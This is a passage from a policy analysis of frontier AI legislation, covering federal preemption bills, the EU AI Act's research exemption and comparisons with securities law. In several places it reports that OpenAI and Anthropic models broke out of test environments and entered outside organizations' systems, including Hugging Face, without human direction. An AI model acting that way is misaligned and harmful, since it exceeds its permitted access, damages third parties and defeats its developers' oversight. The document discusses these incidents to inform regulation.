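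That boundary is hard to apply. A state could require a chatbot company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, because that concerns deployment. But a duty to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm would apply before release, while the harm would come after it. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that courts and regulators will have to settle such cases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on helping people identify AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk, the subject of the federal duties.

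Much of the opposition concerned this mismatch. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* criticized the draft for replacing a state floor with a federal ceiling, which would prevent states from adding stricter rules.

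Bullock's criticism is the hardest for the sponsors to dismiss, because Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed. Bullock still judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

### What happens after three years

The preemption, the developers' duties and the audits would all expire three years after enactment. If Congress did nothing, companies would lose their single national set of rules, and states could enforce their own laws again. This is a better default than the 2025 moratorium offered, because both companies and their critics would have something to lose if the law lapsed.

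The first of three weaknesses, however, is that the federal duties and the preemption are in separate sections with separate expiry provisions. A later Congress could extend the preemption in a spending bill and let the audits lapse, leaving only the moratorium that the Senate rejected. The drafters could have kept this from happening accidentally by making the preemption valid only while the audits were in force.

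Second, Congress would have little evidence when it voted on renewal. The first audits would be due within a year of enactment, and later ones every six months. If the law took effect in January 2027, Congress would have about four rounds of audits before the law expired in January 2030. It would have nothing to compare them with, because the state laws would have been suspended for the whole period.

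The third weakness is that the draft's study requirements are as one-sided as the JOBS Act's review clause. The Government Accountability Office would report on federal laws that hold back AI innovation, but the summary includes no study of what happens after states lose their powers.

### The July bill was narrower but permanent

Obernolte and Trahan collected comments for seven weeks and then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would now preempt state law only on the three subjects its federal rules cover: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing of AI.

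This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even light state transparency rules. The group's praise appears in a release from Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaced state protections and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

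The text itself, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, contains several details that matter more than they may seem to.

- **Expiry.** The section on state law has no end date, whereas the June preemption would have ended after three years. The sponsors gave up breadth but gained permanence, so a state that disliked the federal standard would need a new act of Congress to get its powers back.
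- **"New" obligations.** States could not enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. But SB 53 was already in force when they introduced the bill, and a court could reasonably doubt that its obligations were new. NASAA's complaint about vague preemption wording in the crypto bill applies here too.
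- **Timing.** The bill sets no separate start date for the preemption, so it would apply from enactment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for risk plans and the rules for licensing auditors. For at least that long, the state laws would be gone while part of their replacement did not exist.
- **Thresholds.** A new under secretary of commerce could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to those models without Congress.

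State attorneys general could request audit and incident reports and sue developers for breaking the audit rules. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. States would therefore have weaker enforcement power than under the 1996 Act's savings clause, which let them pursue securities fraud regardless of what the SEC did.

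The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. Here the expiry date applies to a restriction on companies, so official inaction favors the developer. This sensibly protects companies from a government that shuts down a product and never reviews the decision. The expiry is riskier if the danger lasts for years, because officials would have to justify the order again every 90 days.

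### The bills of November and December

The next round of bills took a different approach to state law. Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, none of the three would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

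| Bill | Who would test models | What a developer would need | Republican backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Audits, but no binding federal safety standards | None formally; Trahan is still talking to Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | Federal approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with federal safety standards, before internal use as well as release | Maloy |

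The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties by doing unintended things. It would also let officials limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow, and require human oversight, which in effect could prevent a company from fully automating its AI research.

All three bills would set a federal floor. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a company would still have to report within 72 hours in New York. A floor also makes the bills' delays less dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long at the current pace of AI progress. The three state laws would still apply during the wait, whereas the same delay combined with a federal ceiling would leave a period with no rules.

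The change has a political drawback. Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the first two versions, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether preemption is the reason, but many supporters of a federal standard wanted it mainly to replace state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, though they would still need President Trump's signature.

### Waivers for individual companies

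Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify a federal rule that stood in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The program would end after 12 years. The bill would not displace state law.

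Officials would learn about each product before granting the waiver, as the SEC did with exchange-traded funds. But the SEC was deciding on exemptions from laws it enforced itself. Under Cruz's bill, the agency responsible for a rule would have a limited time to object to a waiver, and if it failed to respond, the White House office could assume it had no objection. An understaffed agency could therefore have its rules waived before it had decided whether to object.

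The table puts the federal measures side by side.

| Measure | What companies could do | State law displaced | What would replace it | End or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 (rejected) | Operate free of most AI-specific state rules | Nearly all AI-specific limits | Nothing | After ten years, later cut to five |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing new | None directly | Nothing | No fixed date |
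| White House framework, March 2026 | Develop AI free of state rules on development | Laws on development | Existing federal agencies | No fixed date |
| SANDBOX Act | Operate under waivers of federal rules | None | Conditions on each waiver | Each waiver after two years, renewable up to ten; the program after 12 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Follow one national rulebook for development | Laws specifically on model development | Risk plans, incident reports and audits | After three years |
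| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Follow one national rulebook on catastrophic risk | State duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, rising with the size of the developer | No end date for the preemption |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Release models that the federal regulator does not block | No stronger state law | Federal duties in addition to state ones | Most SAFE AI measures would start after 18 months |

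### The case for one national rule

A developer sells the same model everywhere and cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote for its legislators. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the supporters' view that consistent national standards encourage innovation and reduce fragmentation. National security is another argument for a national standard, because states have no intelligence agencies and cannot negotiate with China.

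Sponsors Obernolte and Trahan also made a case based on safety in their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They presented a national framework as a way to protect Americans as well as support innovation, and argued that protections should not depend on where someone lives. That is a good reason for a federal law, but it supports a floor just as well as a ceiling. Only the argument about the cost of complying with several sets of rules requires a ceiling.

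That cost is probably small for frontier developers at present, because the three state laws closely resemble each other. A company that reports every incident within 24 hours meets the deadline in all three states. Even if complying with each law cost $2 million a year (an invented figure) and none of the work overlapped, the total of $6 million would be 1.2% of revenue for a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The small businesses in Rutheford Campbell's complaint about state securities review could not spread their legal fees over so much revenue.

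The cost could grow if more states passed laws, especially if those laws conflicted. One state might require a developer to publish details of its safety tests while another required it to keep them secret. Congress has a better reason to prevent such conflicts than to override the laws that exist now.

A patchwork of state laws is more expensive for the many smaller companies that use AI in hiring, lending or customer service, since they face different rules on different products in different states. The June draft and the July bill would both leave most of those rules in place, even though they may well cost companies the most relative to their size. The state laws that the two proposals would displace probably cost the least.

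### The case for state experiments

States acted while Congress was still debating, and the federal bills drew on their laws. DLA Piper notes that the June draft borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws, of which only Illinois's required outside audits. Virginia decided to study independent auditing before requiring it. Without these state laws, Congress would have had much less to work from, and a ten-year moratorium, had it passed in 2025, would have prevented all of them from operating.

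States can also correct mistakes quickly, as Colorado did, whereas Congress was slow to repair its laws on swaps, energy trading and hemp. If a federal ceiling turned out to be too low, the July bill would stop states from filling the gap until Congress or the new regulator raised the ceiling.

Comparing results across states, the usual argument for state experiments, works less well for model development than for most subjects. If a developer changes its model to satisfy California, people in Texas get the changed model too, so comparing harm in the two states would not show whether California's rule worked. Policymakers can still learn from state laws whether a duty is practical, what companies disclose when they have to, and whether auditors find anything.

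Even that takes time. By December 2026, only SB 53 had taken effect, and it had been in force for less than a year. If Congress enacted the June draft's preemption in January 2027, the RAISE Act would be suspended as soon as it took effect, and the first Illinois audits could not take place before 2030.

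## How far does the securities record apply to AI?

No American frontier AI law has been in force long enough to provide much evidence of its effects, so legislators have to look to other fields to judge how a permissive AI rule might turn out. Securities law provides good evidence of how definitions fail and how slowly Congress fixes them, but it is less useful for judging the size of the damage, because AI can cause harm that nobody intended and no court can reverse.

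### Thresholds and the people they leave out

AI laws set thresholds by computing power, much as the accredited investor test used wealth and the hemp law used a percentage of THC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The American state laws start at 10²⁶ operations.

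Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold can become too broad or too narrow. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it, much as inflation carried more households past $1 million, while dangerous models that need less computing may stay below it. The European drafters planned for this better than Congress did with hemp. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, and it can add models that fall below the threshold. Developers above the threshold can argue that their models should not be covered.

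People who adapt someone else's model are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 33 times the amount that normally makes a brand-new model general-purpose. Even beyond that point, they only have to document their own changes. The Commission set the bar high so that small developers could build on existing models, which is reasonable for most of them. But removing a model's safeguards would probably take a tiny fraction of that computing. (The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

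The SAFT had a similar gap, because issuers verified the first buyers but not the public those buyers resold to. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer may meet all its duties while a person who later strips out the safeguards has almost none. Judge Castel closed the gap in Telegram's case by treating the sale and the resale as one scheme, since Telegram's plan depended on the resale. The same argument would be harder to win against a developer that publishes its model, because the developer expects people to adapt it but rarely has a stake in any particular adaptation.

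People who run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may also differ from the users drafters had in mind. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. This exemption suits researchers who share code. It could also suit someone who publishes a free agent that thousands of people connect to their email accounts, though this is so far only a possibility, and the rules for the underlying model would still apply.

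### State regulators and AI scams

During the token boom, state regulators brought more cases than the SEC, partly because defrauded people complain to local officials. NASAA (2025) applied a version of this argument to AI in a December 5, 2025 letter to congressional leaders. It welcomed their decision to leave a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defense bill and urged them not to pass one in any form. It argued that a ban would expose Americans to AI-powered scams and stop states from adapting their rules.

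The evidence on scams is weaker than the conclusion. NASAA's letter cited an FBI warning that criminals were using AI-generated text, images, audio and video in financial fraud. It also cited $50.5 billion in losses to online scams of all kinds over five years, but gave no estimate of AI's share. NASAA's American members had reported AI cases in each of the previous three years, but the number was steady, and most involved "AI washing", in which a seller falsely claims that a trading tool uses AI. States can prosecute that lie under ordinary fraud law. A ban limited to AI-specific laws would not affect that power, although defendants might dispute this if the ban were loosely worded.

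The letter makes a less prominent but more persuasive point about investment advisers and brokers that register only with the states. If they start using AI in ways that existing rules do not cover, no federal agency is prepared to write new ones. A ban could leave state officials able to punish fraud but unable to require, for example, that an adviser check an AI tool's recommendations before acting on them.

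State officials are also less likely to be the first to learn of a different kind of harm, in which AI models get into other organizations' systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 31 Anthropic said that its models had entered three outside organizations' systems during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. A state securities office that relies on complaints from investors would have had little chance of discovering these incidents by itself.

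### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the JOBS Act, lying to investors stayed illegal and the SEC remained responsible for policing the market. A bare moratorium on state AI laws, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would have come with no federal AI rule and no agency to enforce one.

General law would still have applied under a moratorium, and it has some effect. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, and a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, according to related reports listed with Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But such actions mostly come after the harm, and only if somebody learns about it. A moratorium would therefore leave a larger gap than Rule 506(c) did,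 because the SEC at least received a short form from sellers who followed the rule.

Damage from AI can also be harder to undo. Telegram returned $1.2 billion to its buyers, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that even if European regulators could take a model off the market, it might not matter if the model stayed available online.

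Suppose a loose rule lets people cause harm worth *h* a year, lawmakers take *t* years to fix the rule, and courts recover a share *r* of the losses. The net loss is *h* × *t* × (1 − *r*). With a published AI model, the harm can continue for another *s* years after the fix, until the model is obsolete or defenses improve, and there may be nobody to recover the losses from. The loss is then *h* × (*t* + *s*). With hypothetical figures of $100 million a year, seven years to fix the rule, 20% recovered in the first case and five more years of misuse in the second, the losses are $560 million and $1.2 billion.

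The contrast is smaller than it looks, partly because ICO victims often recovered little, which makes *r* low. And if other developers soon publish equally capable models, little of the later harm comes from the first release. The problem does not apply to a model that stays on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access.

The harm in ICO fraud was mostly theft, which is deliberate, but AI can also cause harm by accident. According to MLex, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face left their test environment without human direction. A ban on lying does not prevent such accidents. Preventing them takes rules about precautions, and people have to report near misses so that others can learn from them. Commercial spaceflight is the better precedent here, because investigators examine crashes whether or not anyone was dishonest.

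The JOBS Act exemptions probably explain only a small part of ICO fraud, largely because most fraudulent sellers ignored the law and would have ignored a stricter one. Frontier AI developers are few, well known and rich enough to be worth suing, so most would probably comply with whatever rule applied. A change in the rule would therefore affect their behavior more than it affected that of ICO scammers. A permissive AI rule could do more harm than the exemptions did, but a strict one would also burden developers more.

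### The EU's research exemption

The European Union has already had to deal with an early permission that may have turned out broader than anyone intended. Article 2(8) of the AI Act has three parts:

- The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before "their being placed on the market or put into service".
- Developers must still follow other EU law while they do this work.
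- "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to somebody else or for the developer's own use in the EU. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU AI Act, the research exemption is meant to support innovation and respect freedom of science. The recital explicitly includes research aimed at products.

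Duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, just after the two companies' disclosures. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

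Scannell thinks the exemption covers the tests. In remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes from Euronews, Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. On this reading, the stage of development determines whether the exemption applies. The companies were testing unreleased models and meant the tests to be isolated.

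An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the other reading, that the Commission would not police the testing itself but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, similarly told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

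| Point in dispute | If the tests are exempt | If the Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| Had the companies put the models to use? | No, they were only testing unreleased models | Possibly, since the Commission says internal use might count as market placement |
| Was this "testing in real world conditions"? | No, the companies planned closed tests | In effect yes, once the agents reached live systems |
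| Do safety duties start before release? | Only for a model that the Act already covers | Yes, because developers of the riskiest models must manage risk throughout development |

The answer may depend on what else the companies were doing with the models. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before any of these incidents, Pistillo (2025) of the AI testing group Apollo Research interprets the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On this reading, the exemption would have ended if staff were already using a model for their ordinary work. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

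A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo considers it narrow too. To separate science from product development, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly by scale (less than a tonne of a substance a year) and by controlled conditions. Pistillo suggests that regulators can be more lenient with such research because controlled conditions limit the damage when something goes wrong, though if something escapes, the conditions have failed to contain it. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale and results from a scientific project can end up in the next commercial model.

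On the wording alone, Scannell's reading is stronger for a model used only in tests. Article 2(8) has no exception for accidents that affect the market, and the sentence about real-world testing reads most naturally as covering deliberate trials on real users. The Commission's case is much stronger if it can show that staff were using the models, or that the companies neglected risk duties for models already on sale. Bloomberg's sources pointed to a failure of risk assessment during internal research as a possible ground.

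The drafters meant to exempt AI companies testing their own products, so this isn't repurposing. But a test could now break into another company, which makes the case closer to the drift that inflation caused in the accredited investor test. Anyone checking only for unexpected users of the exemption would have found none.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the AI Act but left Article 2(8) unchanged. OpenAI disclosed its breach later that month, too late to inform the amendments. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law needs updating if the exemption is that broad. The Commission could propose a change without waiting for the full review in 2029.

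Narrowing the exemption would have drawbacks too. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemptions already fit current research badly and leave scientists unsure whether they are covered. A change aimed at OpenAI could add to that uncertainty for small university laboratories without lawyers.

### A voluntary framework that was hard to refuse

In the United States, a permissive rule moved in the opposite direction. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) reports that President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to submit models for review but expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance. The order also created a classified process, controlled by the director of the National Security Agency, for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can plan very little around a classified test,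 whereas hemp sellers knew from the hemp law's threshold exactly what to avoid.

Within weeks the government was deciding who could use particular models. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Later in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few organizations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

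*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) also describes the policy as de facto licensing, as does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted it. Agreement between critics of different politics is some evidence for the label. But a license requirement normally means that nobody can sell without permission, and the best-documented interventions concern two companies over one month. "Pressure backed by other laws" is more exact, though the effect on a company under that pressure might be much the same.

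Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. But a court can only stop an order that someone challenges, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. The government also didn't need the order, because officials can find new uses for an old rule just as sellers can. They used export control law, which people usually associate with keeping sensitive goods from foreign rivals, to take a product away from the American public as well.

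The order's drafters had denied the government a formal power to block a release. One possible lesson is that alarmed officials without such a power improvise with whatever laws they have, leaving companies with less certainty than a written licensing rule would have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The article also suggests that a long feud between Anthropic and the administration mattered more than the model did. If so, the episode is weaker evidence about permissive rules in general, because an administration with a grudge might misuse a formal power too.

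### The case for doing less, and its critics

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for restraint in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT. Dickinson argues that lawmakers have to guess where a technology is going and cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to guess well. The largest companies have the most to gain from shaping detailed rules, so rules meant to restrain them can end up protecting them from competitors. Agencies also amend rules so slowly that mistakes stay in place. Dickinson would rely on general law about injury, contracts and fraud, which courts can adapt one case at a time. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that industry standards can grow out of experience, whereas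 licensing may shut out the next generation of companies.

The securities record supports part of Dickinson's argument. The SEC stopped AriseBank's sale with an emergency order under existing law, and courts applied a test from 1946 to tokens in 2020. But Dickinson's objections also apply to permissive statutes. Congress needs just as much foresight to decide that a technology will not need state rules for ten years. The hemp definition, which loosened the law, was a technology-specific rule that became hard to amend. If general law is the best protection, Dickinson's argument supports leaving Congress out altogether and is hard to reconcile with a federal moratorium that could limit what state courts and legislatures do.

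General law is also weakest against irreversible harm. If a published model helps someone build a weapon, a lawsuit may compensate the victims, if the developer can pay, but it can't withdraw the model. The prospect of a lawsuit may make developers careful beforehand, so how well Dickinson's approach works depends on whether they expect to lose in court and to still exist when damages are due.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri of the Peking University School of Transnational Law disputes the claim that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race (Abiri, 2025). Abiri rejects three assumptions behind it: that the lead would last, that rules slow development substantially, and that the country would end up safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so sacrificing safety for speed would give only a brief advantage.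 Meanwhile the risks, such as AI's help with biological weapons, would spread to everyone.

A shrinking gap shows that leads have been short, but even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. The claim that regulation can help innovation comes largely from studies of environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges in the notes, and one review in that field found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Small effects are more a reason to doubt that regulation would be disastrous than to expect it to help. In finance, the JOBS Act seems to have had mixed results, with more IPOs but not cheaper ones.

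Both sides think companies capture policy, but Dickinson expects large firms to write the regulations, while Abiri expects them to lobby the regulations away. Both could be right about different firms, or about the same firm in different years. As with expiry dates, the practical test is who benefits if no one acts.

### What carries over into drafting an AI law

Reporting duties carry over best, and they should work better for frontier AI than they did for tokens. Few token sellers filed Form D, but officials know who the frontier developers are. Voluntary cooperation has already disappointed the AI Office, and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally, since the incidents happened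 before release. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 explicitly covers risks from developers' internal use of their models, while the EU Act does not specify whether internal use is covered. A reporting duty still needs a second source of information, because a company may not notice an escape or may prefer not to report it. The EU now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

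An AI law's savings clause needs to be wider than the one Congress wrote in 1996. That clause preserved the states' power over fraud, which suited a market where the main danger was dishonesty. An AI law that preserved only fraud enforcement would leave states unable to act when an honest company's agent damages a hospital's computers. The clause would also have to name negligence, product liability, computer crime and consumer protection. It should also cover state rules for people whom only states supervise, such as the investment advisers in NASAA's letter.

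Exemptions, like preemption, should be narrow. The EU's research exemption depends on a system's stage of development, so it can still apply after the activity has become harmful. Drafters could specify an event that ends it. For example, a test could lose the exemption as soon as the system acted on someone else's computers without permission, and the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident. To spare small laboratories, the reporting duty could apply only above a computing threshold, provided that officials could add models below it, as the Commission can. The wording would still need care, because a research program that reads public websites also interacts with other people's computers.

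Expiry dates do less for AI than for securities. When a permission to sell investments lapses, sales under it stop, but models published under a lapsed permission remain available. For releases that nobody can undo, the default rule has to take effect before release. One option is a notice period during which officials can object for stated reasons, and after which the developer can go ahead if they have not. The SEC's reviews under Regulation A give a rough idea of the drawbacks, since they typically took more than two months and still let Longfin through. AEI's worry about protecting incumbents applies here too, so the period would have to be short and limited to the most capable models.

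The American experience of June 2026 suggests that even an otherwise permissive law should also define emergency powers. A statute could let officials suspend a release for a fixed number of days on published grounds, with a quick appeal to a court. Companies would dislike the power, but they would at least know the conditions for its use. The expiring orders in the July FRONTIER Act are a reasonable model for a short crisis.
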